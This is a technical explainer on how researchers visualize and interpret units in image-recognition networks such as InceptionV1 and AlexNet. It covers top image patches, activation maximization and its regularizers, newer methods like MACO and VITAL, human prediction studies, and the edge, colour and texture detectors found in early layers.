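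According to the survey, nine patches may also show only one of several kinds of input that activate a unit, and the collection may not contain the most informative image. Top patches also come only from the far end of an axis, whereas Dey and colleagues spaced their rows of patches evenly along it.

### Activation maximization

An image made from scratch need not contain a branch. Activation maximization usually begins with random noise, and the number it increases is called the objective. For one position, the objective is the unit's value there:

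objective = activation of unit z at position (i, j)

For the whole channel, it is the sum over the map:

objective = sum of the activations of unit z over all positions

The one-position objective changes only the pixels inside one receptive field and usually leaves a single patch of pattern surrounded by the original noise. The channel objective fills the image, often with many copies of the same pattern. *Feature Visualization* used the channel objective for most of its pictures.

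Each step then applies the rule

new image = old image + step size × gradient

The gradient gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the objective would rise if that value rose slightly. A 227×227-pixel colour image has 154,587 such values, and a single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. Training uses the same calculation to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

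A conv1 unit is the simplest case. It computes a weighted sum of colour values, so the derivative for each value is its weight. Each step therefore adds a faint copy of the filter to the same 11×11 square, until the filter hides the noise. For deeper units, the gradient changes from step to step because changes in the image switch ReLUs on or off in earlier layers.

The ReLU can also keep the optimization from starting. If the starting noise leaves the unit at zero throughout its map, the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Maximizing the value before the ReLU avoids this.

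Dey and colleagues avoided activation maximization because of its effects on other units, which can end up responding even more strongly than the target. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for AlexNet's "hartebeest" output is likely to activate "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike. If the aim is to see what distinguishes a unit from the rest of its layer, they suggest maximizing its share of the layer's activation:

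share = exp(activation of this unit) ÷ sum of exp(activation) over all units in the layer

But the share can also rise because the other units fall, even if the unit of interest responds no more strongly. For output classes, *Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing the raw values gives better pictures than maximizing the shares. It seems sensible to use the raw value first, then check which other units the image activates.

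### Why plain ascent produces noise

Plain gradient ascent raises the activation effectively, but the resulting image usually looks like coloured static. The objective does not favour images that resemble photographs, and hardly any of the possible combinations of the 154,587 input values do. The optimizer can therefore find fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but would never appear in a photograph. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network mislabels them.

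*Feature Visualization* says that the reasons for the fine patterns are not fully understood, but suggests that strides and pooling play an important part. For example, AlexNet's first layer moves an 11-pixel kernel four pixels at a time, so along a row, most pixels fall under three placements of the kernel, but every fourth pixel falls under only two. In two dimensions, a pixel falls under 9, 6 or 4 placements. The gradient therefore tends to contain a faint grid with a period of four pixels, whatever the unit responds to, and hundreds of optimization steps can make the grid visible.

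Remedies for this noise are called regularizers. Most of the important ones date from 2013 to 2017.

#### Penalties on fine detail

The most direct remedy subtracts a penalty from the objective:

objective = activation − λ × roughness

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common measure of roughness is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 have the same average brightness, but the first has a total variation of 5 and the second has a total variation of 1. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect to the penalty.

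Real edges are also differences between neighbouring pixels, so the penalty softens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter reduces this softening because it blurs mainly within regions and preserves strong edges. Smoothing needs the most care in early layers, where a unit may respond to the fine detail itself.

#### Random shifts, rotations and scaling

The next remedy is to shift the image slightly in a random direction before each step, so that only patterns that tolerate small shifts can build up. If a checkerboard with one-pixel squares shifts sideways by one pixel, every light square becomes dark. A checkerboard that raised the activation may now lower it, so the gradients from many random shifts largely cancel. A shape 40 pixels wide hardly changes when it shifts by one pixel, so its gradients add up.

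*Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels at each of 2,560 optimization steps, then shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops off the padding.

#### Fourier coordinates and decorrelated colours

The optimizer can use a Fourier parameterization, which means it changes the strengths of waves that add up to the image instead of changing pixels directly. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, so the method scales each wave by its typical strength. Suppose a broad wave typically has strength 100 and a fine one has strength 1. If both have the same gradient before scaling, plain gradient ascent on the scaled coordinates moves the broad wave 10,000 times as far, because the scaling multiplies its gradient by 100 and then multiplies the resulting step by 100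 again when the step is converted back into an image.

Colours need similar treatment because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. The method measures their correlations in the training images, then replaces them with three uncorrelated colour coordinates.

Neither change alters the objective, so the best images stay the same, but the optimizer takes a different path and may stop at a different local maximum. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether these changes only speed up the search or also act as a regularizer. Its images were still improving slowly when the optimization ended, so the path probably affects what people see.

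MACO, a 2023 method by Fel and colleagues, works with the magnitude (strength) and phase (position of the peaks) of each wave that makes up an image. It fixes the magnitudes at those of a typical image and optimizes only the phases, so fine noise cannot grow stronger than fine detail in an ordinary photograph. This rules out many unnatural images but far from all of them, since natural magnitudes with random phases give a cloudy texture that looks nothing like a photograph. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO on the summed activation of several units, therefore claims too much when it states that the fixed magnitudes keep the result within the distribution of natural images.

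#### Learned image priors

The strongest regularizers learn from photographs what images look like. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a generator, a second network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The optimizer changes the code instead of the pixels. At each step, the generator produces a picture, the network under study processes it, and the gradient passes back through both networks to the code.

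The pictures are far more realistic, with natural colours and whole objects. But if a picture shows a complete candle on a table, the unit may respond only to the flame, and the generator may have added the rest because candles usually look like that. A strong prior therefore brings back the problem of the bird and the branch, because the picture doesn't show which part the unit responds to. The pictures also vary little and resemble the unit's top nine photographs.

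### Several kinds of input for one unit

A single synthetic image, like nine similar patches, can show only part of what a unit responds to. Starting from different random noise helps little, because the optimizer usually produces much the same image.

*Feature Visualization* optimizes several images at once and adds a diversity term to the objective that rewards differences between them. To compare two images, it uses a table, the Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of units in a layer:

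entry for units A and B = sum over positions of (activation of A × activation of B)

The entry is large when A and B respond strongly at the same positions. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers.

Suppose a map has two positions, and in one image A has the values 1 and 0 there while B has 0 and 1. The table's entries are 1 for A with itself, 1 for B with itself, and 0 for A with B. Swapping the positions leaves the table unchanged, so the similarity is 1 and rearranging the same elements earns no reward. If A and B both have the values 1 and 0 in another image, all the entries are 1 and the similarity to the first image falls to 0.71.

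The diversity term corrected a plausible misreading of one unit in InceptionV1's mixed4a. A single optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the term added, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to fur in general. The real photographs supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The diversity term can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, including eyes.

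The weight of the diversity term also needs tuning. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for InceptionV1 did not work well on other networks, and that the best setting could differ even between units in the same layer. For each unit, they searched for the largest weight at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph in the dataset. Generating one batch of images took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics card.

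An older approach builds the starting image for ascent from photographs. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) searched 50,000 validation images for the 1,000 images or patches that activated a hidden unit most strongly. They described each one by the activations of the unit's whole layer, at a single position if the layer was convolutional. They then placed images with similar activations near each other on a two-dimensional map and clustered the map into groups. For each group, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre and started ascent from the blurry result.

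For the "bell pepper" output, starting images based on the class's training photographs led to separate pictures of red peppers, green peppers and peppers on a cutting board. Ordinary ascent tended to mix such things in one image. However, the researcher chooses the number of groups. An algorithm set to find ten groups will find ten even when the unit responds to only one kind of thing, so ten different pictures are not in themselves evidence of ten kinds of input.

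The same paper introduced a bias towards the centre of the image to reduce the repeated fragments that ascent tends to produce. Heavy smoothing first produces one blurry object in the middle, and later steps refine the central pixels more than those at the edges. This suits units that detect whole objects, but it would make a texture unit appear to need a centred object when it doesn't.

### Real patches against synthetic images

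Real image patches show what activates a unit along with whatever else usually appears with it. Synthetic images can leave out these extra features, but they may show patterns that never occur in real images. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from gradient ascent without regularization to real images, with learned priors close to the real images. Images nearer the real end are easier to recognise, but it is harder to tell how much of their content is due to the unit alone.

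The procedures work well together. If a synthetic image shows only feathers while the patches show birds, the unit is more likely to be responding to feathers than to whole birds. If the synthetic image shows a pattern that appears in none of the patches, it may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

### Newer methods that stay closer to real images

Two recent methods don't search for the single most activating image. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from a unit's top patches, each taken from a different photograph, and optimizes a synthetic image so that units in a few earlier layers have about the same spread of values as they have on those patches.

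VITAL compares two maps by sorting the values in each and averaging the squared differences between the sorted lists. Suppose a unit in an earlier layer has the values 0, 9, 0 and 1 on a patch and 9, 0, 8 and 7 on the synthetic image. Sorted, these are 0, 0, 1, 9 and 0, 7, 8, 9, so the penalty is (0 + 49 + 49 + 0) ÷ 4 = 24.5. The synthetic image has three strong responses where the patch has one, as happens when ascent fills a picture with copies of the same eye. If the synthetic image had the values 1, 0, 9 and 0 instead, the penalty would be zero, because sorting discards their arrangement.

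Matching everything in the patches would copy the branch along with the bird. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit under study. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the unit's activation backwards through the network and divides it among the values that produced it. In an example from ResNet-50, one earlier unit responds to animal ears and another to the background, but only the first is relevant to the ear detector under study. The correction depends on the accuracy of these estimated scores.

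In the comparisons by Görgün and colleagues, VITAL's class images look much cleaner than MACO's, which still contain many repeated patterns on modern networks. All the methods tested, including VITAL, have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, which is unsurprising for VITAL because sorting discards positions. VITAL takes two to three minutes to generate an image for a hidden unit.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose describing a unit or direction by a whole distribution of images. They look for the distribution that reaches a chosen average activation while departing as little as possible from natural images. Departure here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution has a simple form:

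new probability of an image ∝ natural probability × exp(β × activation)

A larger β gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose 90% of images have activation 0, 9% have activation 5 and 1% have activation 10. With β = 0.5, the shares become 26%, 31% and 43%, so the strongest images form the largest group but moderate ones remain. A fixed threshold of 4 would keep only the last two groups, and 90% of the images kept would have activation 5. Zhou and colleagues argue that thresholds therefore tend to favour images that only just qualify, and that a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

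The new method draws images from this distribution with a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and pushes each step slightly towards higher activation. The test covered 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. These features came from a form of dictionary learning rather than from single units. Four people who didn't know which method had made the images rated sets of four from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92, and MACO averaged 1.92.

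The difference is large but comes from very few raters. The scale also gave higher scores to visually informative images, which favours methods with a strong image prior even if their images misrepresent the feature. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that such a prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that are important to the model.

### What people can predict from the examples

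A better test of an explanation is whether it lets someone predict a unit's response to a new image. Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced such a test in 2021, and Zimmermann and colleagues extended it to nine vision models in 2023.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, either real or synthetic. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units, chosen at random rather than by variance, and avoided the first convolutional layers. About 30 people saw each unit in each condition. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

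Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time with real examples, and accuracy differed little between models. Synthetic examples helped less in all seven models where both kinds were tested. On ResNet-50, accuracy with synthetic examples was close to chance when the new photographs were slightly less extreme. The researchers had no method they considered sound for making synthetic images for the two vision transformers.

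Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples was easier to interpret from synthetic images than an ordinary ResNet-50, as one would expect if such patterns are part of the problem. Real examples were still far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the adversarially trained network.

The choice between real and synthetic images also affects which units seem clear. The correlation between a unit's scores with real and synthetic examples was 0.37 in InceptionV1 and only 0.11 in ResNet-50, so a unit with a confusing synthetic image may still have clear top patches. Units that fire rarely were not reliably easier to interpret, so a researcher cannot find the readable units by selecting for sparse firing.

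Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost all models when the example images were real, but for two models at most when they were synthetic.

The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task for two of the models but replaced the nine strongest images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to.

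| Model | Accuracy in the 2023 study | Accuracy with uninformative images | Participants in the 2026 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 62 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 46 |

Participants still did better than chance, probably by elimination. The least activating images remained on the screen, so a new photograph that resembled them was likely to be the wrong choice. In ResNet-50, this accounts for up to 10 of the 33 percentage points above chance. Subtracting this baseline also reverses the order of the two models, because the vision transformer gained more over its own baseline. The correction is rough, since people may rely less on elimination when the strong examples are informative, but it shows that small differences between models in the 2023 study mean little.

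In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would respond in a new image, so there was no wrong alternative to eliminate. The features came from sparse autoencoders. On a scale where chance is 50, a conventionally trained vision transformer scored 86 and four newer models scored between 71 and 80. These scores support the view that newer models are not automatically easier to interpret. Because participants saw a MACO image, nine real images and heatmaps together, the experiment cannot settle whether real examples beat synthetic ones. The 2023 result is still the stronger evidence on that question, though its synthetic images predate MACO and VITAL.

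### Whether synthetic images show how a network handles photographs

People may fail to learn from a synthetic image because it is hard to read. A more serious possibility is that the image might activate the unit in a way that photographs never do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues investigated this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first circulated in 2023), using modified networks, an ordinary network and a mathematical argument.

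They first built networks that make activation maximization produce misleading images. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images still being optimized, with 99.49% accuracy. A few extra units use its output as a switch. One resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximization produces a picture of a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

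A second trick needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so an added unit can stay inactive until the activation exceeds the highest value reached on photographs, and then determine the synthetic image. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the synthetic images of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Few people studying a public network need to worry about sabotage, but the experiment shows that a unit's synthetic image can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

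Geirhos and colleagues applied the sanity check to an unmodified InceptionV1. They made synthetic images for its output classes and compared the activations these caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored around 0, so the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for a real cat as the activations for a real aeroplane were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

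This is strong evidence that the synthetic images activate the output through unusual patterns of activity in earlier layers. But the check covers one network, one method from 2017, and output classes instead of hidden units. A picture made of many cat faces without a background will produce different activations in early layers than a photograph of a cat, even if it correctly shows which shapes matter. Differences in the middle layers are more worrying, since units there are supposed to detect the textures and parts that the picture displays. A hidden unit in an early layer also has far fewer layers before it in which the processing of synthetic images and photographs can differ.

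The mathematical argument is about what anyone could infer from perfect synthetic images. The unit is modeled as a function that assigns each possible image an activation between 0 and 1. The reader sees the images with the lowest and highest activation, along with both values, and has to predict the activation for any other image. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if the reader knows that the function is a trained neural network.

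An example with functions of a single number shows why. Suppose one function stays near 0 until just before the right end of an interval, then jumps to 1, while another jumps almost to 1 near the left end and creeps up the rest of the way. Both have their minimum at the left end and their maximum at the right, so a reader who sees only those two points can't tell the functions apart. In the middle, one is near 0 and the other is near 1, so the reader can't even tell which extreme the middle value is closer to.

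The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, where the reader knows nothing else about the unit and the prediction must hold for every possible image, including static. Synthetic images may still be informative about typical units and photographs, and participants in the 2023 study did better than chance with them. The same reasoning applies to a single top patch, which places no limit on a unit's response to other images. The practical advantage of real patches is that a researcher can easily look at many more of them.

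Geirhos and colleagues accept that synthetic images are useful for exploration, but they advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis and recommend combining them with real examples. They cite 2024 work showing that an adversary can manipulate real examples too. For future methods, they suggest either moving away from activation maximization or building networks with a more restricted structure. VITAL and the distributional approach both do the first. VITAL makes activations in earlier layers resemble those caused by photographs. The sanity check measures something close to this resemblance, so passing it would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that wasn't designed to produce it.

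## Early layers: edges, colour contrasts and simple combinations

In the first convolutional layer, researchers can check what a unit seems to detect, judging by the image patches that activate it most, against its weights. These weights apply directly to the pixels' colour values, so researchers can view them as a small image.

### Checking a reading against the weights

A first-layer filter in AlexNet has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel it covers. To display the filter, add a constant so that a weight of zero becomes mid-grey, and scale the weights to the screen's range. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right then looks light on the left and dark on the right. (Some software stores colours in the order blue, green, red. If the display assumes the opposite order, a red detector looks blue.)

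This picture also shows the unit's best input, because among all patches with the same sum of squared values, the one with the same pattern as the weights gives the largest value before the ReLU.

Photographs rarely contain the exact pattern that a unit's weights fit best, so its top patches may look rather different. For example, a row of weights −1, 2, −1 fits a thin bright line. It gives 2 for a line with values 0, 1, 0 and only 1 for an edge with values 0, 1, 1, but an edge with three times the contrast gives 3. The top patches of this unit could therefore all be strong edges, and only the weights would show that it fits lines better.

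Examining the weights can also correct an overly ambitious interpretation of a unit. MIT CSAIL lists automatic labels for the 96 first-layer units of an AlexNet-type network, based on how well each unit's strong responses overlap with labelled regions of photographs. Thirteen units get a label, and one of these labels is "sky". That unit's strong responses and the labelled sky overlap in only 6% of the area they cover together. Because its receptive field is so small, the unit probably responds to a plain colour or brightness that skies often have.

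In InceptionV1's second convolutional layer, conv2d1, the weights apply to the outputs of conv2d0 rather than to colours. Each unit has a 1×1 kernel and therefore 64 weights, one for each unit in conv2d0. A weight of 0.8 on the seventeenth unit is hard to interpret without knowing what that unit responds to.

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, deal with this by placing a synthetic image of each input unit beside its weight. For a quick look, they also compress the input channels to three, shown as red, green and blue. This image shows the spatial layout of a filter's weights, but its colours stand for mixtures of units and have no meaning of their own. Any reading of the second layer therefore relies on readings of the first.

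### Gabor filters

Many first-layer filters resemble a Gabor filter, which is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, notes that a filter of this kind followed by a threshold such as the ReLU is a good approximation of a simple cell, one of the cell types in the primary visual cortex. Dey and colleagues used the following formula for their artificial layer:

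g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) ÷ 2σ²) × cos(2πx′ ÷ λ + ψ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The exponential is a bell-shaped bump that makes the weights fade with distance from the centre. Its width is σ, and γ makes it longer or shorter along the stripes. The cosine produces the stripes, and three numbers control it:

- The frequency, 1/λ, sets how close together the stripes are. Dey and colleagues used 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel, so the pattern repeats every 3.3 to 5 pixels.
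- The angle, θ, turns the pattern. At 0° the stripes are vertical, and at 90° they are horizontal.
- The phase, ψ, slides the stripes sideways under the bump, which changes whether the centre is light, dark or on a boundary.

With λ = 4, σ = 2 and θ = 0°, the middle row of a 7×7 filter has these weights:

| Phase | Weights from left to right | Pattern that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0, −0.61, 0, 1, 0, −0.61, 0 | Bright line |
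| 90° | −0.32, 0, 0.88, 0, −0.88, 0, 0.32 | Edge, bright on the left |
| 180° | 0, 0.61, 0, −1, 0, 0.61, 0 | Dark line |
| 270° | 0.32, 0, −0.88, 0, 0.88, 0, −0.32 | Edge, bright on the right |

Adding 180° to the phase reverses the sign of every weight, which matters because of the ReLU. The table illustrates this with two smaller filters. The first is a 3×3 filter with a bias of zero, in which every row is −1, 0, 1, and the second has all the signs reversed. The table gives their responses to three patches, each made of three identical rows.

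| Patch, one row | Sum | After the ReLU | Reversed filter after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uniform: 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed edge: 1, 0, 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The uniform patch gives zero at any brightness because the positive and negative weights cancel. The reversed edge gives −3, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the unit's output is the same for both patches. A network needs both filters to detect both kinds of edge. A bias of −1 would lower the response to the first edge from 3 to 2 and reduce the output to zero for edges with less than a third of its contrast.

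### conv2d0: Gabors and colour contrasts

In 2020, Olah and colleagues sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families that respond to similar things. They formed the families by hand, and some are little more than convenient groupings. According to *Distill*, an item about the survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, two families, detectors for lines and detectors for contrasting colours, make up 85% of the first layer, conv2d0.

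Dey and colleagues count 28 Gabor filters among the layer's 64 units. About 27 of the others are colour-contrast units, and the remaining nine or ten fit neither group. Nearly every Gabor filter has a partner with the signs reversed, as the edge example would suggest.

A colour-contrast unit responds when one colour lies next to a roughly complementary one. Suppose the left half of a filter has weights of 1 for blue and −0.5 for both red and green, and the right half has the same weights with opposite signs. With one pixel on each side, blue beside yellow gives 1 + 1 = 2. White beside black gives zero, because white has equal amounts of all three colours and the weights on each side sum to zero. The unit therefore does not respond to a black-and-white edge that would strongly activate a Gabor unit.

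Dey and colleagues expected four colour contrasts in this layer: green with purple, orange with blue, green with red, and blue with red. Independent component analysis with 16 components recovered all four, along with the frequency, angle and phase of the Gabors. Principal component analysis did not recover the green–red contrast or the frequency. Dey and colleagues were looking for properties they had already listed from the 2020 survey, and they warn that this risks confirmation bias. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the survey's families fit the layer than that no other families exist.

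The filters in conv2d0 are messier than those in most networks, probably because InceptionV1 predates batch normalization and other techniques that make deep networks easier to train, so little of the training signal reached the first layers.

### conv2d1: edges regardless of phase

Some conv2d1 units respond to an edge at a given angle whichever side is bright. These are complex Gabor units, named after the complex cells of the visual cortex. One way to build such a unit is to give equal positive weights to a Gabor unit and its reversed partner. If s is the first filter's sum before the ReLU, the total is

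ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|

In the edge example, this gives 3 for the edge, 0 for the uniform patch and 3 for the reversed edge.

The pair's response still depends on where the stripes lie. As a striped pattern slides under the filter, s rises and falls like a cosine, so |s| drops to zero twice in every cycle. A second pair, with stripes a quarter of a cycle further along, responds most strongly at those points. If φ is the position of the pattern within its cycle, the four units together give |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which stays between 1 and 1.41. *Filter Banks*, a textbook chapter, describes combining cosine-phase and sine-phase Gabor filters in what it calls quadrature pairs. The classical model of a complex cell instead squares the two filters' responses and adds them, which gives cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 at every position. The max pooling between conv2d0 and conv2d1 adds further tolerance of small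 shifts.

Phase indifference is easy to miss in a single synthetic image, because the image shows stripes in only one phase and can look just like the image for a simple Gabor unit. For a complex unit, a diverse batch of images, like those Cadena optimizes, should include stripes in several phases. The top patches are quicker to check and should include edges of both polarities.

Voss and colleagues often multiply the weights of successive layers together, ignoring the ReLU, to picture how a deeper unit depends on an earlier layer. This method fails for complex Gabors in the second layer because the products for a Gabor filter and its reversed partner cancel. The resulting picture is uniformly grey, although the unit responds strongly to edges. Voss and colleagues report the same kind of cancellation for units deeper in InceptionV1.

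Among the other families in conv2d1, some Gabor-like units are less selective for angle than those in conv2d0, and low-frequency units respond to broader patterns. Colour-contrast units become less sensitive to position. Other units respond to single colours or to several colours at once, and hatch units respond to crossing lines.

A few units remain uncategorised, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, examined one of them, unit 44. She used a sparse autoencoder, which fits new directions so that each activation vector is a combination of only a few of them. The unit contributes to several directions, including brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. So a unit can lack a simple description as early as the second layer. Gorton calls her work a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count, so it is unclear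 how common such units are.

She also found that the PyTorch conversion of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a widely used library, changed the response normalization, which significantly altered the network's behaviour. Dey and colleagues used Lucent for their images. If they also used its version of the network, their conv2d1 results may describe a slightly different layer from the one in the 2020 survey. Their conv2d0 results would not be affected, because the normalization comes after that layer.

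### conv2d2: lines, corners and the first textures

The third layer has 192 units with 3×3 kernels, so it can combine edges from neighbouring positions. About a quarter of them (48) respond to a single line longer than a Gabor filter's stripes. Others respond to corners, tiny curves or lines that spread apart, and one responds to a very small circle.

A line unit can have a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 on each of three vertical-edge units, positioned one above the other. A line through all three positions produces an output of 3 − 1 = 2, while a fragment that covers two produces 1 and a fragment that covers one produces 0. Real units also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern, such as a small curve that touches the line.

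Much of the rest of the layer responds to textures and colours. Some units respond to hatching, and others to fine or coarse texture. Colour centre-surround units respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another. A handful of units respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field. Receptive fields in this layer are only 19 pixels wide, so "texture" here means a few repeated marks.

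### AlexNet's first two layers

The 96 filters in AlexNet's conv1 are larger but have familiar patterns. *GaborNet* (2019) shows them as an example of a first layer made up mostly of Gabor-like filters.

Zeiler and Fergus found a clearer difference in conv2. They took each unit's strongest responses and projected them back to pixels by running the layers in reverse, returning each pooled value to the position it came from. For AlexNet, the pictures contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns caused by sampling too coarsely. AlexNet's first layer samples the image every 4 pixels. At that spacing, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels produce the same sequence of values as stripes that repeat every 20, so conv2 cannot reliably distinguish fine detail from coarse.

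The artefacts disappeared with 7×7 filters and a stride of 2, which InceptionV1 also uses. The share of ImageNet validation images whose correct category was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and stride together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In the modified network, second-layer units respond to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, much like the units in conv2d2.

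The usual mixture depends on what the network learns to do. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network trained to recognise artificially coloured photographs. Nearly all of its first-layer filters respond to colour and have no clear orientation. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), an AlexNet trained without labels on ordinary colour images also has mostly colour filters. The same method produces edge detectors when the images first pass through a Sobel filter, which extracts edges. Even where Gabors dominate, some first-layer filters have more complex shapes, as *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) shows.

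### What a high-variance list would favour

Gabor units tuned to broad patterns should have higher variance than those tuned to fine ones, because broad patterns are much stronger in natural images. If the amplitude of a wave halves when its frequency doubles, a unit tuned to the higher frequency has a quarter of the variance, before the ReLU, of one tuned to the lower frequency, provided the two filters have equally large weights. This is an inference from the statistics of photographs, not a measured ranking.

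Brightness filters should also have higher variance than colour filters. Suppose the red, green and blue values at a pixel each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. If each filter's squared weights sum to 1, a filter that adds the three colours equally has a variance of 2.8, and one that subtracts green from red has a variance of 0.1. A list of units ranked by variance would therefore tend to start with coarse brightness edges, with fine Gabors and colour contrasts further down. In conv2d1, complex Gabors should rank high because they respond to both polarities and so fire about twice as often as simple Gabors.

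Training could undo this by giving larger weights to the filters for weak signals. Zeiler and Fergus noticed that a few first-layer filters dominated during training, and they shrank any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1. The ranking in their network therefore depends partly on that limit. An easy way to test the inference in conv2d0 would be to count the colour-contrast units among the 20 highest-variance units. If variance were unrelated to family, there would be about eight, and a much smaller number would support the inference.

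### Why deeper units may be harder to read

The readability of these layers doesn't show that the whole network is readable, because first-layer units are unusually simple. Up to the ReLU, a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixel values, so one small picture and a bias describe it completely. Its small receptive field also helps, since a 7×7 patch can contain few things. A deeper unit can respond to two unrelated patterns, and no single picture of its weights would reveal this.

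Researchers who examined InceptionV1 unit by unit estimated in 2020 that they understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the first five layers. If coverage means the same level of understanding, they understood about 850 early units and only about a quarter of the later ones. These are rough estimates by people who had put great effort into the task, and they may reflect how long each layer takes to study as much as how readable its units are. Even so, success in interpreting conv2d0 is poor evidence that a unit ten layers later can be interpreted.

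## Middle layers: textures, curves and patterns

In InceptionV1's mixed3a, a unit's receptive field is up to 59 pixels wide, about three times the width in conv2d2. A piece of mesh, a patch of fur or a complete arc can fit inside it. By mixed4a the width is 171 pixels, most of the image.

The synthetic images in *Feature Visualization — Appendix* make mixed3a look like a layer of textures, and mixed3b like a layer of more complex but still very local ones. The channel objective exaggerates this impression because it fills the image with copies of one small pattern. For example, a tiling of arcs looks like fish scales, even if a single arc is enough to activate the unit.

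Cadena, Weis and colleagues found a unit in VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, that at a single position responded most to a circular pattern in the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left. When they optimized a larger image for the unit's response across many positions, the circle disappeared and the image looked like a field of slanted edges. It is therefore worth making a one-position image as well before calling a middle-layer unit a texture detector.

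### Families in mixed3a and mixed3b

The 2020 survey of InceptionV1's early layers includes the 256 units of mixed3a and the 480 of mixed3b. Two families make up most of conv2d0, but Dynamically Typed counts over a dozen families in mixed3b. Individual families are small. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies 15 such detectors in mixed3a, or 6% of the layer. The ten main curve detectors in mixed3b make up 2% of that layer.

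A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and a coarse or smooth pattern on the other. Nobody had predicted such units, but they make sense for photographs, where a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. Entezari and Bair (2019) also found that some units in the early to middle stages of convolutional networks respond to boundaries between blurred and sharp regions.

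Boundary detectors in mixed3b combine the change between detailed and smooth texture with other cues, such as a change of colour. They respond to a change in either direction, so the same unit can respond to fur against a smooth wall and to a smooth cup against grass. Their synthetic images and top patches are easy to mistake for those of ordinary edge or curve detectors.

Some mixed3a units respond to the absence of colour. Almost all of their large weights are negative and connect to colour-sensitive units in conv2d2. Suppose such a unit has a bias of 2 and a weight of −1 on each of two colour units. A grey patch that leaves both colour units at zero gives 2, while a patch that brings them to 1.5 and 1 gives −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. The unit's top patches might include a newspaper, a snowy road and an old portrait, which all lack colour but have no object or texture in common.

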